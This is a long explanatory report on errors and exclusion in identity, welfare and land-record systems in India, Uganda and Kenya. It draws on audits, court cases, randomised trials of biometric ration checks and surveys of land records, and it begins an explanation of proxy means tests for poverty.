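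At the time of the audit, UIDAI charged 50 rupees to change personal details such as an address and, from May 2020, 100 rupees for a voluntary update of biometrics. Of the 30.4 million successful biometric updates in 2018-19, 22.3 million were voluntary. The auditors took the voluntary updates as evidence of poor scans at enrolment. That is probably right for many of them, but the category also includes people whose fingers had changed through injury and people following UIDAI's advice to update every ten years. About 54 million other updates that year changed personal details, and many of those people must have moved house. Counts of updates therefore give only a rough idea of how many entries were wrong, and they leave out everyone who never noticed an error or could not afford to fix it.

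Birth dates are especially hard to fix. A resident can change theirs once. A second change requires a special procedure, which may involve a visit to one of UIDAI's eight regional offices. An elderly person whose first correction introduced a new mistake could face a long journey to prove they are old enough for a pension.

The auditors objected to the fees residents paid to repair bad scans, because UIDAI could not tell why a person's biometrics had failed and residents were not at fault for poor capture. They also found that UIDAI had not penalised its main technology contractor, which was responsible for the matching systems, for missing its biometric performance targets.

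UIDAI did not give the auditors access to its customer complaint files, its document system or the details of authentications. It had no regional breakdown of people issued more than one number, and it had never analysed why authentications failed. An audit like this is good at finding missing controls, but it cannot estimate how many of the 1.29 billion entries are wrong.

UIDAI accepted the auditors' recommendations in October 2020, but unexplained rejections continued after the audit. In June 2026, according to SupremeToday, the Bombay High Court told UIDAI to give written reasons to people it rejects and to maintain a "facilitation mechanism" so that they don't have to go from office to office.

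### Uganda's ID requirement for grants and clinics

India's Supreme Court held in 2018 that no deserving person should lose a benefit because authentication failed, and that people should have other ways to prove their identity. Uganda has been much stricter. A 2015 law requires public service providers to ask for a national ID number or the card, known as Ndaga Muntu, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights gateway or gatekeeper*. These services include the Senior Citizens' Grant, a cash payment to people over 80.

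During fieldwork for the 2021 report *Chased Away and Left to Die*, researchers saw health workers deny a child urgent care because the mother had no card, and the workers relented only when an angry crowd intervened, according to Biometric Update. A focus group member in Nebbi told the researchers that officials had insisted an old man come in person for a biometric check, though he was too ill to travel. Fieldwork of this kind shows how people lose services but not how often, because the researchers sought out people who had been excluded.

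Three Ugandan organisations that sued the government in April 2022 estimated that a third of the population had not managed to register, had errors in their files or had never received a card, Biometric Update reported. The figure comes from one side of a lawsuit and combines three problems that need different remedies. The claimants wanted the court to order the government to accept what one of them, Unwanted Witness (2022), called "alternative forms of identification". They did not ask it to abolish the ID.

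The Attorney General replied that without a credible system for checking identity and age, the government could not ensure that benefits reached the right people, according to Daily Monitor's *AG asks court to dismiss petition against use of national IDs*. That is a reasonable argument for having a register but a weaker one for refusing all other evidence, especially when the register may have the wrong birth date. The World Bank found that service providers internationally more often accept the national ID as one of several proofs than insist on it.

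Uganda's High Court upheld the existing rules on 10 June 2025. The only detailed account of its reasoning available here is second-hand, from *The Ghost in the Machine*, a GlobalSouth.AI article that draws on a claimant's press statement. According to the article, the court held that Ndaga Muntu was not a "digital ID system" because it works mainly offline. If so, the reasoning is irrelevant to exclusion, since a clinic can turn away a woman without a card whether or not its computer is online. The article also reports that in a recent drive Uganda registered about 13 million people but printed only about 1.7 million cards.

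### Kenyan citizens in the refugee database

In Kenya, thousands of people have had trouble getting national identity cards because they are listed as refugees, although they are Kenyan. Kenyan families living near the Dadaab and Kakuma refugee camps, many of them ethnic Somalis, registered their children as refugees during droughts to get food and medical care. In 2007 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, began taking refugees' fingerprints, partly to stop fraud in food distribution, and the Kenyan government took over the database in 2016, according to Inter Press Service. When the children grew up and applied for identity cards, officials found them in the refugee database and refused their applications.

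In these cases, the fingerprints do belong to the applicant, but the record wrongly labels the applicant a refugee. Better matching software would therefore only find and refuse more of these people. The same problem arose with the American voter lists, where officials acted on correct matches and would still have cancelled valid registrations.

Human Rights Watch (2025) says tens of thousands of people are affected and describes them as de facto stateless, unable to open a bank account, get a driving licence or receive government benefits. The usual estimate is 40,000, which Inter Press Service attributes to Haki na Sheria, the Kenyan rights group that took the government to court. The government's own checks provide a better lower bound. According to the petitioners, committees vetting people's claims to citizenship had cleared 14,762 people in Garissa County and more than 4,500 in Wajir.

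Clearance often did not get people out of the refugee database. The High Court of Kenya's *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025) describes the case of Sahal Abdi Amin, whose uncle registered him at a camp in 2003, when he was eight. A committee cleared him in August 2020, but his name was still in the database when the court ruled in January 2025. However, The Star (2022) reported that about 12,000 people had come off the database and received cards by May 2022.

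The government argued that the petitioners had caused their own misfortune and that false registration was a crime. Justice Onyiego agreed that they had lied but found that hunger and the lack of basic services had driven them to it, and held that nobody loses citizenship by birth through false registration. The judge gave the government 60 days to remove from the refugee register everyone the committees had cleared. The court said it could not declare people still waiting for vetting to be citizens, and instead ordered the committees to resume work within six months. The petitioners had complained that the committees asked for documents such as grandparents' identity cards, which is a lot to expect of families who had registered as refugees to get food.

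In a second ruling in July 2025, the same judge held that a child born in Kenya to one Kenyan parent is a citizen even if the other parent is a refugee (Mwakilishi, *Kenyan High Court Upholds Citizenship Rights for Children of Mixed-Status Parents*, 2025).

People can have difficulty finding out which register they are in. According to the Pulitzer Center, officials in Garissa told a man named Adan in 2019 that he was not in UNHCR's database, but the following year, when he needed a birth certificate for a passport application, he learned that he was. The Elephant reported that another man's fingerprints were recorded in the Kenyan system as "deformed fingers" and that he received an ID only in 2025. In April 2026, more than a year after the court's 60-day order, a woman named Amina told Inter Press Service that she had shown the registrar her parents' Kenyan identity cards but was still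 waiting for her own.

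## Randomised trials of biometric identity checks

Neither an audit nor a lawsuit can establish how many people lose a benefit because of an identity check, since some people who go without it would have done so anyway. In early 2017, in parts of the Indian state of Jharkhand where ration shops did not yet scan fingerprints, 15% of households with ration cards got no subsidised food in a given month. To measure how much scanning adds to that figure, researchers have to compare such places with similar ones where scanning has begun, and the surest way to make the two groups similar is to choose at random which places start scanning. Economists have done this in two large Indian programmes, both of which matched fingerprints and then applied a fixed rule. Neither trial tested software that predicts who is poor or dishonest, so the results don't show whether such predictions are accurate.

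### Fingerprint machines in Jharkhand's ration shops

India's Public Distribution System, the country's largest welfare programme, entitles each member of an eligible household to 5 kg of grain a month at no more than a fifth of the market price. Licensed dealers sell the grain from local shops, but they can make far more by selling it on the open market, so a lot of it never reaches the households. By one estimate, 44% of the grain in Jharkhand was diverted in 2011-12. Economists call this loss "leakage" and measure it as the gap between the value of the food the state sends to the shops and the value households receive.

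In August 2016 the state began giving dealers machines that checked customers' fingerprints against Aadhaar. For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the government to randomise the order in which the machines arrived. They drew 10 districts at random from 17 that were home to 15.1 million beneficiaries. A lottery then chose which 87 of the 132 blocks in those 10 districts (sub-districts of about 96,000 people each) got machines first, while the other 45 waited until spring 2017. The researchers surveyed about 3,800 households up to four times and compared what those households had received with the state's records of what it had sent.

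In most shops the machine worked online. The dealer typed in a ration card number, and the screen listed the people on the card whose Aadhaar numbers had been linked to it, or "seeded". The dealer picked the customer's name and the customer pressed a finger on the scanner. After three failures the customer could ask for a one-time password by text message, but rural Jharkhand had only 40 phone connections per 100 people. If the card had no seeded number, the screen listed nobody, and the state had given dealers no manual way to bypass the machine.

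### What the fingerprint checks changed

The checks did not reduce leakage. In the blocks still waiting for machines, the state sent food worth 579 rupees per card per month and households received 463 rupees' worth, so 20% leaked. Where shops had machines, leakage was 14 rupees higher (95% confidence interval from about 10 lower to 38 higher), and the average value households received was 1 rupee lower (95% confidence interval from 25 lower to 23 higher).

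A fingerprint check can stop a dealer from claiming food for a "ghost", a listed household that does not exist. But when the researchers tried to find the households in their sample, at most 3% turned out to be ghosts. A dealer can still scan a real customer's finger and hand over less than the full ration. In these months the state also kept sending each shop its full quota regardless of how much it had sold, so a dealer lost nothing by turning a customer away.

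The monthly cost to households of collecting food, in time and fares, rose by 7 rupees from a base of 41, with an interval from about zero to 14. Wasted trips doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26 per household per month. The time spent on visits was also more valuable, probably because families could no longer send whoever was free.

The share of households that received nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points. Muralidharan and colleagues extrapolate this to nearly 300,000 people, but the confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 5 points, so the true number could be close to zero or twice as large.

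The harm is much clearer among the 23% of households that had no Aadhaar number on their ration card before the machines arrived. The value of the food they received fell by 49 rupees a month (confidence interval 14 to 84), or about 13%. Their chance of getting nothing rose by 10 percentage points (confidence interval 5 to 15), from about 15%. Households that already had an Aadhaar number on their card received the same value as before, on average.

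The unseeded households were poorer and less educated than the rest, and they lost food even though the state was working hard to link their cards. In the blocks with machines, the share of cards with at least one number had risen from 76.5% to 94.5% by October 2016. About three quarters of the unseeded households had therefore been linked before the survey period began in January, and the losses probably fell mostly on the remainder. Missing links between the two registers did more damage than weak mobile signals, which many critics had expected to be the main problem. The effects were no worse where the signal was poor.

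The randomised comparison covers only January to March 2017, because the waiting blocks got their machines in April and May. Some of the losses could therefore have been temporary problems with the new system. The researchers had left out Ranchi, the state capital's district, because its shops had started earlier. Khalid reported in *Aadhaar, Biometrics, and the PDS in Jharkhand* that a significant fraction of Ranchi's cardholders still could not buy their rations a year after the checks became compulsory. That suggests the problems persisted, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many of those people would have missed their rations even without the checks.

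### The deleted ration cards

A household with an unseeded card could also lose its place on the list. Between October 2016 and May 2018 the state deleted 144,161 ration cards, 6% of the total and three times the share it had deleted in the previous two years. It deleted 36% of the unseeded cards and 2% of the seeded ones. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate from their survey data that 88% of the deleted cards belonged to real households.

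If the state meant a missing number to identify ghost cards, it was correct for about 12% of the cards without a number, whereas picking cards at random would have been correct for at most 3%.

The comparison is descriptive and was not part of the experiment. Some real households may also have been ineligible, but Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, economists who had studied the state's ration system before the trial, argue that few were, because most rural households in Jharkhand qualify. They say the government listed the cancellation of "fake ration cards" among its achievements and did not tell the cardholders their cards had been cancelled. One cancelled card belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger.

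### Counting the grain

In July 2017 the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send to each shop, a step known as reconciliation. Suppose a shop needs 100 kg a month to serve everyone on its list, and its machine shows that it sold 70 kg in June. The dealer should have 30 kg left, so the state sends only 70 kg in July. Dealers can then no longer profit every month from grain that customers never collect.

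The state, however, calculated each dealer's stock from the day the machine was switched on. A dealer who had handed out 85% of the grain for eight months would appear to have 120% of a month's supply in store (8 × 15%), so the state would send nothing in the first month. Many dealers had already sold that grain or let it spoil. On average, the records showed 7,715 kg in stock at the shops that had received machines first and 3,346 kg at the others.

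Reconciliation started everywhere at once, so there was no randomised comparison. Muralidharan and colleagues instead measured how far deliveries and receipts departed from their trend over the previous six months. They used sugar, salt and kerosene as a check, because the state did not reconcile those goods. Deliveries and receipts of rice and wheat fell sharply in July, but those of the other goods did not.

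| Change in July 2017, in rupees per card (95% margin) | Blocks with machines since 2016 | Blocks with machines since spring 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Rice and wheat the state sent | −182 (±5) | −92 (±6) |
| Rice and wheat households received | −62 (±15) | −20 (±15) |
| Leakage | −121 (±18) | −72 (±20) |
| Beneficiaries receiving nothing | +13 points | +4.3 points |

Deliveries fell by 37% in the first group of blocks. The household survey showed that a third of the cut was food that legitimate customers no longer received. An official who looked only at the delivery records could have reported the whole cut as savings from reduced fraud, and officials often made this kind of claim.

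Customers also gave their fingerprints for more grain than they took home. They had a reason to go along with this, because the more grain a shop recorded as sold, the more the state would send it the following month.

Dealers and customers complained, and the state suspended reconciliation after four months. It brought the policy back in August 2018, after the study had ended.

Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.2 and 1.7 million additional people received nothing in July 2017. The range depends on whether the seven districts they did not study resembled the blocks that got machines early or those that got them late. Adding the 0.3 million from the fingerprint checks gives 1.5 to 2 million people who lost access to their benefits at some point. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) give the same figure in the version published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*.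 Many of these people may have lost access for only a month. The range does not allow for sampling error.

### The dispute over "pain without gain"

Before the trial's results came out, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi surveyed 890 Jharkhand households with Khalid and concluded that the fingerprint checks had caused "pain without gain". The trial supported this conclusion, and both teams agree that it fairly describes the checks on their own. In 2020 the teams disagreed about reconciliation.

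Drèze and colleagues objected first to the publicity for the trial. In newspaper articles and a tweet, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar had said that leakage fell, and had given the impression that their randomised experiment had shown it. They replied that they had never meant to mislead, but accepted that they should have distinguished this finding from the experimental results.

The critics also doubted that the fall in leakage meant much. The state had told dealers to hand out old stock, and some still had part of it, so for a few weeks customers received more grain than the state was sending. Drèze and colleagues called this a temporary recovery of past leakage, and added that by the fourth month leakage was above its earlier trend while households were still getting less. Estimates in the later version of the paper support this. They imply that by October 2017, in the blocks that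 got machines first, leakage was about 32 rupees per card above trend and households were receiving about 23 rupees less.

Muralidharan and colleagues replied that they preferred to rely on the first month because the state followed its own rules more closely then. Later, as pressure grew, official records showed many dealers with negative stocks of grain, which is impossible. The researchers also pointed out that nobody had offered another explanation for a sudden drop in July that affected only rice and wheat and was larger where the machines had been recording for longer. Even before July, dealers with machines expected the going bribe for a shop licence to be 72% lower, though only about a third of dealers answered that question.

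Reconciliation probably did cause the fall in July, but the state was already relaxing the policy within weeks, so the fall is weak evidence of what a lasting policy would do. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi made this their main point when they closed the exchange with *Balancing corruption and exclusion* (2020). They saw no convincing evidence, experimental or otherwise, of a sustained reduction in leakage.

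The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the state had ignored past stocks and started every dealer at zero. Because the lottery had determined which shops built up long records, they could separate the effect of reconciliation itself from the effect of a large recorded stock. Had dealers started at zero, deliveries would have fallen by 59 rupees per card and households would have gained 7 rupees, with an interval from a loss of 18 to a gain of 33. On this estimate, the harm came from the way the state introduced the policy.

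Drèze and colleagues found this very speculative and doubted the statistical method. Muralidharan and colleagues replied that a random lottery is the textbook basis for the method. They are right if having a machine for longer affected households only through the recorded stock. But dealers who had used the machine for eleven months may also have learned to get round it, and the survey can't rule that out.

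Some recipients could also lose rice even if the average recipient gained. The critics give the example of a widow whose fingerprints don't scan. Before reconciliation, the dealer could give her rice anyway, because it cost him nothing. After reconciliation, the state treats any rice he gives her without a recorded scan as still in his shop and deducts it from his next delivery.

### The smartcard trial in Andhra Pradesh

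Drèze and colleagues suggested that smartcards would keep sales records more simply and reliably than Aadhaar. Muralidharan and colleagues, who ran the trial, had already tested something similar in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, where the state used biometric smartcards that worked offline to pay pensions and wages under the national rural job guarantee. Their 2022 review describes a lottery among the sub-districts of eight districts with about 20 million rural residents. The first group got the cards in 2010 and the last two years later.

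Payments improved on almost every measure. Workers waited 29% less time for their wages and spent 19% less time collecting them. Their weekly earnings from the scheme rose by 24% while government spending stayed the same, because less money went missing on the way. This leakage fell by 12.7 percentage points, from 30.8%, and in the pension programme by 2.9 points, from 6%. Muralidharan and colleagues found no evidence that the cards excluded anyone. Around nine in ten users preferred the new system, while in Jharkhand only 44% of people had a favourable opinion of the system there.

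The reform combined the cards with a new way of paying wages. Wages had previously passed through the same local official who reported how much work people had done, and the new system sent them through a bank and its agent in the village. The researchers attribute the faster, more convenient payments to the agents, because people without a card benefited too. They attribute the fall in leakage to the cards, because it appeared only among people who had enrolled. Both conclusions rest on comparisons that were not randomised.

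The state moved much more slowly than Jharkhand. It had piloted the cards for four years in other districts and never made them compulsory. A village switched to the new payment system once about 40% to 50% of its beneficiaries had enrolled, and those who had not enrolled were still paid. Two years after the rollout, fewer than half of all payments involved a biometric check. When a scan failed, staff could take the person's fingerprints on paper or have a trusted local official vouch for them. Jharkhand had over 90% of its shops on the new machines within six months. Nearly a quarter of its cards were unseeded at the start, and text-message passwords were the only alternative to a biometric check.

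Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the difference to political priorities. Andhra Pradesh's government wanted to improve the service and let workers and pensioners keep the money that officials had been taking, while Jharkhand's wanted to spend less. The researchers don't think state capacity explains the difference, because Jharkhand installed its system faster even though it ranked 17th of 19 states on an index of governance and Andhra Pradesh ranked third.

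However, nobody randomised the fallback routes. The two programmes also differed in what they delivered, who delivered it and which technology they used, so the trials cannot measure how much of the difference in results came from letting people prove their identity in another way. The best evidence for fallbacks is that Jharkhand's losses were concentrated among people who had no fallback. Andhra Pradesh's Krishna district later introduced Aadhaar checks in its ration shops and let village officials approve a sale when the technology failed. A survey there found that 2% of beneficiaries had been denied rations because of technical failures, which the researchers said were resolved quickly. But Krishna is the state's richest district, and the survey had no comparison group.

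Complaints were a poor guide to performance in both states. In Andhra Pradesh, local officials who had lost income from corruption kept reporting malfunctions, and the government nearly scrapped a programme that worked. In Jharkhand, activists reported that real families were losing food, but many officials dismissed them as ideological opponents of Aadhaar. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend regularly phoning a random sample of beneficiaries to ask whether they have received what they are owed.

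### Fewer checks and better preparation

Governments can also reduce exclusion before the identity check by encouraging people to renew their identity cards on time. *Expanding access to identification cards and social programs* (Reyes, Roseth and Vera-Cossio, 2025) reports an experiment in Panama that did this. Renewals rose by 10 percentage points and access to government transfers by 3.6. A simple reminder of the expiry date worked better than one that also offered online renewal, because people struggled to use the website.

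Governments can also check people less often. To remove ghost beneficiaries, a government can verify its list once or every few years. It needs a scan at every sale only if people are to collect their food from any shop. Ideas for India's *Aadhaar that doesn't exclude* describes a plan in the state of Madhya Pradesh to check each household's biometrics once a year, using agencies unconnected with the ration shops, and then give households bar-coded coupons to exchange for food. The agencies' commission would have risen with the number of people they served, giving them a reason not to turn anyone away. The state abandoned the plan just before it was due to start, so it remains untested.

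A survey in Rajasthan gives a rough idea of how many authentication failures fewer checks could prevent. About 96% of beneficiaries there could authenticate within four attempts. If each monthly check carried an independent 4% risk of failure, 39% of people would fail at least once a year (1 − 0.96^12), compared with 4% under a single annual check. If the same people failed every month, 4% would fail under either schedule, but monthly checks would deny them food for the whole year unless someone was allowed to override the machine.

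## Field surveys of digitised land records

Checking a land record takes more work than asking a household how much grain it received that month, as researchers could in Jharkhand. Someone has to establish who owns a field, who farms it and where its edges run. India's Department of Land Resources, which funds the digitisation of land records, has commissioned research institutes to make these checks in a few villages per state. Their results range from almost no errors to errors in most records. The systems they examined are databases and scanned maps, not AI.

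### What "percentage digitised" counts

The national programme began in 2008, and the central government has paid for all of it since 2016. The latest figures are in *Implementation of Digital India Land Records Modernization Programme (DILRMP)* (2026), which the Standing Committee on Rural Development and Panchayati Raj presented to Parliament in August. The figures for November 2024 come from the department's dashboard and are reproduced in *Study on Evaluation of Quality of Land Records* (2025), by Jain, Bhandari and colleagues for the National Council of Applied Economic Research in Delhi.

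| | November 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records of rights computerised | 95.6% of villages | 99.81% of available records |
| Cadastral maps digitised | 59.9% of 37.3 million maps | 97.42% of available maps |
| Text and maps linked | 72.0% of villages | 84.32% of villages |
| Registration offices computerised | 95.73% | 95.73% |
| Registration offices linked to land offices | 88.56% | 88.56% |

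These percentages measure work done on files, and none involves comparing a file with the land it describes. Kamala's entry of 12 acres would count towards the 99.81%. The word "available" also excludes land that nobody has ever recorded, such as much of the community land in the north-eastern states.

The percentages are unreliable even as a measure of the work done. The last two rows are identical to the second decimal place after 14 months, which suggests nobody had updated them. The share of maps rose by 37 points in the same period, but the committee does not say how many maps there are, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from scanning and how much from a change in what officials count.

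The share of maps reported as digitised can depend on which maps officials count. The dashboard listed Telangana as having digitised 0.2% of 3.3 million maps. Rao, Katiyar and Moid report in *Evaluation of Quality of Land Records in Telangana* that the state had digitised 10,253 of its 10,480 maps, or 98%. The larger total probably includes sketches of individual fields, and the smaller one only village maps.

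"Digitised" can also mean different things. A scanned map is only a picture, while a vectorised map stores each boundary as a line that software can measure. The dashboard listed 86% of Punjab's map sheets as digitised. But Jain and colleagues learned from patwaris (the officials who keep village land records) that none of the ten villages they asked about in the state had digital maps. Some landowners had photographed their plot on the village map and considered that their digital copy.

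The department told the Standing Committee on Rural Development and Panchayati Raj that digitisation does not necessarily make old maps more accurate, and that without new surveys it may preserve old errors. About a third of the budget originally approved for 2021–26 was for surveys and related technology. In February 2026 the department promised to collect figures from each state on the errors people had reported since computerisation. The committee's August report contains no such figures.

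### Asking owners about their records

Jain and colleagues set out to cover every parcel in eight villages, two each in Punjab, Chandigarh, Delhi and Rajasthan. The villages had 2,798 parcels, and the team interviewed an owner for 1,342 of them. The government owned another 904. The team could not reach the owners of the remaining 552, who lived elsewhere.

Most of the owners Jain and colleagues interviewed were satisfied. In the two Punjab villages, owners of 99% of the 507 parcels surveyed said that the record named the owner correctly, and just as many said that the area was right. The researchers put the error rate at about 2% to 3% and noted that even this would affect a very large number of people. India had 369 million records of rights in late 2024, so the same rate nationwide would mean 7 to 11 million faulty records. Jain and colleagues also warned that their eight villages, chosen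 with the help of state officials, cannot represent four states and territories.

The true rate is probably higher, because the survey missed the owners most likely to have a problem. Someone who lives in another city may not notice for years that an entry is wrong. In one Delhi village, Raghu Pur, the team could not reach the owners of 440 of the 721 private parcels. The team also dropped two villages from its original selection because they turned out to be uninhabited.

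Owners may not have been comparing their land with the current record. In Punjab, 27% were relying on a copy more than five years old, and only 10% had ever seen the map of their parcel. The patwaris reported no difference between recorded ownership and actual possession in the ten Punjab villages, but Jain and colleagues caution that patwaris may be biased because admitting errors would reflect badly on their own work.

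The team's notes on individual villages are less reassuring than its percentages. In Holambi Kalan, in Delhi, many parcels were still in the names of dead owners, and residents said some of their mutation applications had been pending since 2019. In both Chandigarh villages, the owners of every private parcel had divided it among themselves, but the records did not show the divisions.

Area is especially hard to judge by eye. In Telangana, Rao and colleagues interviewed 1,079 people in two villages, nearly all of them landowners. About 95% saw no difference in area between the land, the map and the written record, although the state's last land survey took place between 1936 and 1949. Most farmers know the area of their field from the written record, so their agreement is weak evidence that the record is right.

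Some of the answers also contradict each other. In the village of Lingareddipalle, 150 people said that the area in the text differed from the area on the map, but only 56 said there was any difference between the text, the map and the ground. At least 94 people must have given inconsistent answers, since a text and a map that disagree cannot both match the ground. The executive summary also wrongly reports that 85.5% found a difference between the areas in the text and on the map, when 85.5% said the areas agreed.

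### Fields with several owners

The same Telangana survey produced the worst figure of the three evaluations. When asked whether the recorded ownership matched the situation on the ground, especially where ownership was shared, 78.2% of respondents said no.

About four fifths of the reported mismatches came from one village, Kundaram, where 670 of 671 people said that the record did not match. In Lingareddipalle, 174 of 408 said so. Kundaram's near-unanimity is unusual for a survey and may partly reflect how the interviewers put the question, which also asked about buildings on the land. But many mismatches would be likely anyway, because Telangana's register assigns each parcel to a single holder. If three brothers inherit a field and keep it together, at least two of them will be missing from the record, even if the entry follows the state's rules exactly.

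Other states list co-owners, often many for a single parcel. In Haryana, the Indian Institute for Human Settlements (IIHS) examined 100 parcels in two villages for its draft *Evaluation of Quality of Land Records Haryana*, and 84 had more than one owner. In a separate check of online records from 12 villages, the average number of owners per parcel ranged from 3 to 15 across the villages, and one parcel had 72.

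Either format can cause errors in software that uses land to decide who is poor. Suppose six siblings jointly own 12 acres, or two acres each. In a register like Haryana's, a program that adds up every parcel on which a person's name appears will credit each sibling with 12 acres, and a five-acre limit will exclude all six. In a register like Telangana's, the one sibling on the record appears to own all 12 acres and the other five none. Those five may pass a land-based poverty test, but they will have trouble claiming benefits meant for farmers.

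Haryana's land records state each person's share, so a careful programmer could divide the area correctly. But the state does not link the records to Aadhaar numbers, so the programmer would still have to distinguish between people with the same name.

### Correct by the state's rules

IIHS found that the text of the records was correct by the state's own rules for 89 of the 100 parcels in Haryana, but matched the situation on the ground for only 51.

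| What the surveyors found | Parcels | Correct by the state's rules? |
|---|---|---|
| The text matches the ground | 51 | Yes |
| The family has not applied for a mutation since the owner died | 32 | Yes |
| The state has approved a mutation, but the new owner is not yet in the owner column | 6 | Yes |
| Nobody updated the record after the state acquired the land or someone applied for a mutation | 6 | No |
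| The entry is wrong, for example because of fraud or an earlier owner's name | 5 | No |

The 32 inheritance cases largely explain why the satisfaction figures from other states are so high. Haryana updates the record after a death only if the family applies, and families seldom apply until they need to. The owners of 29 of these 32 parcels apparently told the surveyors that their records were accurate and up to date, even though the person named was usually their father or grandfather. They were answering honestly, because everybody in the village knows whose field it is. But a computer in the state capital that compares the land register with a list of living farmers will find no match.

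The six approved mutations result from a practice that predates computers. When land changes hands, officials write the number of the mutation order in a remarks column. They replace the old name in the owner column only when they rewrite the village's whole record, once every five years. A buyer can read the remarks and look up the order, if someone has uploaded it. A program that reads only the owner column will treat the seller as the owner for up to five years.

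In Haryana, registering a sale starts the mutation automatically, and an official normally approves it within 12 or 13 days, including ten days for objections. The software shortened the wait for a decision, but the delay moved to data entry. In October 2024 the state still had about 229,000 unfinished mutations, and in 59% of them an official had approved the change but nobody had entered it in the system. By January 2026, 17 states had some form of auto-triggered mutation, and farmers' support payments can also depend on mutation.

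An owner who found an error in Haryana had to apply on paper to the patwari, and the correction then took a few months to pass several checks at state headquarters. Telangana accepts applications online and corrected 22,709 records in the year to March 2024, about one in 380. Like the counts of Aadhaar updates, this figure leaves out errors that nobody reported.

### Text and maps

An evaluation in Haryana found that land maps did worse than textual records. Only 38% to 54% of parcels had maps that matched actual possession. The surveyors inferred this from what owners told them about how they used the land, without measuring any boundaries.

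The lower figure of 38 consists of 15 parcels with one owner and 23 whose owners farmed them jointly. None of these had an internal division that the map could have omitted. The owners of another 54 parcels had agreed who held which part but had never applied for a formal partition, so the map showed one undivided field. A map could therefore have an accurate outer boundary and still fail this test. In 16 of those 54 cases the owners still farmed the land jointly, and counting these as a fit appears to give the upper figure (38 + 16 = 54).

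Some uses of land records depend on knowing who farms each part of a shared field, and others do not. If a flood destroys one end of a field shared by brothers, a compensation office needs to know which brother farms that end, but a tax office that charges the family as a whole does not. The percentage of maps counted as accurate therefore depends on which use the surveyor has in mind.

Even when owners formally partition their land, the map on the website often doesn't change. The patwari draws the new line in red ink on a paper map, and a technician has to copy it into the digital version. By July 2024 Haryana had done this for 1,819 of its 7,103 villages. Half of the surveyed owners who had partitioned their land said the online map did not show it. The state's website offers these maps over drone photographs, which makes them look more current than they are, and buyers can't tell which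 villages are up to date. In Telangana, all 1,079 respondents said officials had recorded partitions only in the text of the land records.

The records also often missed changes in land use. Twelve of the Haryana parcels were no longer purely farmland, mostly because the owner had built a house. The twice-yearly crop register noted the change for three of them, and the record of rights for none. In other cases the government had acquired land and built a road on it, but the register still listed the previous owner.

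None of the three evaluations can give a true error rate. The Haryana surveyors found their 100 parcels through snowball sampling, in which one respondent leads to the next, and the two villages were chosen in consultation with officials. An unbiased estimate would require a random sample of parcels, including those of absent owners. A surveyor would have to measure each boundary, and someone would have to trace ownership through deeds and owners' deaths.

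### What digitisation has improved

Digitisation has made land records much easier to obtain. Haryana issues more than 2.5 million copies a year, and anyone can look up an entry online for free. Loans were also recorded well. Owners of 51 of the 100 Haryana parcels had borrowed against their land at some point, and the record showed the loan every time. In the Punjab villages, 99% of owners who had borrowed said the loan was on the record, but of the few who had repaid, only 82% said the record showed the repayment. Loans are probably recorded so well because a bank loses money if they are not. Nobody has a similar interest in recording that a loan has been repaid or that a landowner has died.

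Economists have measured some of the wider benefits by comparing places that computerised earlier with places that did so later. This design is weaker than a randomised trial because it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Klaus Deininger and Aparajita Goyal's *Going Digital* (2012) used it to study the 387 registration offices of Andhra Pradesh, with quarterly bank lending figures from 1997 to 2007. Computerising an office increased lending in urban areas, and the effect grew over time, but there was no effect in rural areas. Cuts in stamp duty, the tax on registering a sale, had a much larger effect. The study covered the offices that register deeds and mortgages, but not the record of rights, on which most welfare checks rely.

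Sabrin Beg's *Digitization and Development* (2022) studies the Pakistani province of Punjab, which computerised its rural land records district by district. It found that land ownership did not shift, but landowners became more likely to rent out their land and take up work outside farming. Farms grew larger as land moved to more productive farmers. A plausible reason is that owners no longer had to remain on their land or stay on good terms with the local record keeper to be sure of keeping it.

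Better access to records and more secure ownership can bring these gains even if many entries are out of date, because owners who want to sell, borrow or rent have a reason to correct their entries first. But a pension department that checks its whole list against the register also uses entries that nobody has had a reason to correct.

There is much less evidence for claims about the national economy. Jain and colleagues repeat an estimate that digitising land records could raise India's GDP by up to 1.5%. Their source is a newspaper report of remarks by Giriraj Singh, then the minister responsible for the programme.

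## Accuracy tests of poverty prediction where incomes are not recorded

Many governments want to pay or charge people according to their income but have no income register. Land ownership is a poor substitute, and where most people work informally, there are few payslips or tax returns. Governments usually predict income with a proxy means test instead. Researchers can check these predictions more easily than they can check a land register, because some household surveys record what families consume.

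### How a proxy means test works

The World Bank economist Margaret Grosh helped formalise the method in the mid-1990s, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that studied Kenya's version in 2026. A government starts with a national survey of several thousand households. The survey measures consumption, the total value of the goods and services a household uses, because people report spending more accurately than earnings. It also records ordinary facts about each home and family. *Household poverty classification in data-scarce environments* (2017) gives the typical example of whether every child between 6 and 12 attends school.

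Statisticians then fit a regression that links these facts to the logarithm of consumption:

log(consumption) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is an answer and each b is its weight. Taking the logarithm stops a few very rich households from dominating the fit. It also means each answer multiplies the estimate. If owning a fridge has a weight of 0.2, it raises the estimate by 22%, because e^0.2 is about 1.22.

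Statisticians normally fit the formula on some households and test it on others. A common measure of accuracy is R-squared, the share of the variation in log consumption that the formula accounts for. It would be 1 if every prediction were right and 0 if the formula did no better than predicting the average for everyone. Officials then ask the whole population the same questions and give the benefit to households whose estimated consumption is below a chosen cut-off.

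### Why the poorest look richer than they are

Suppose ten families give identical answers to every question, but their actual consumption ranges from 6,000 to 24,000 shillings a month, with an average of 13,000. The formula has to give all ten the same estimate, and the average minimizes the squared errors (leaving the logarithm aside). That estimate is more than double the consumption of the poorest family and about half that of the richest.

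The errors cancel out across the ten families, but not among the poorest people in the country. Those people tend to be poorer than others who gave the same answers, because of something the questions don't cover, such as illness, debt or a failed harvest. The richest tend to have had good fortune that the questions don't cover either.

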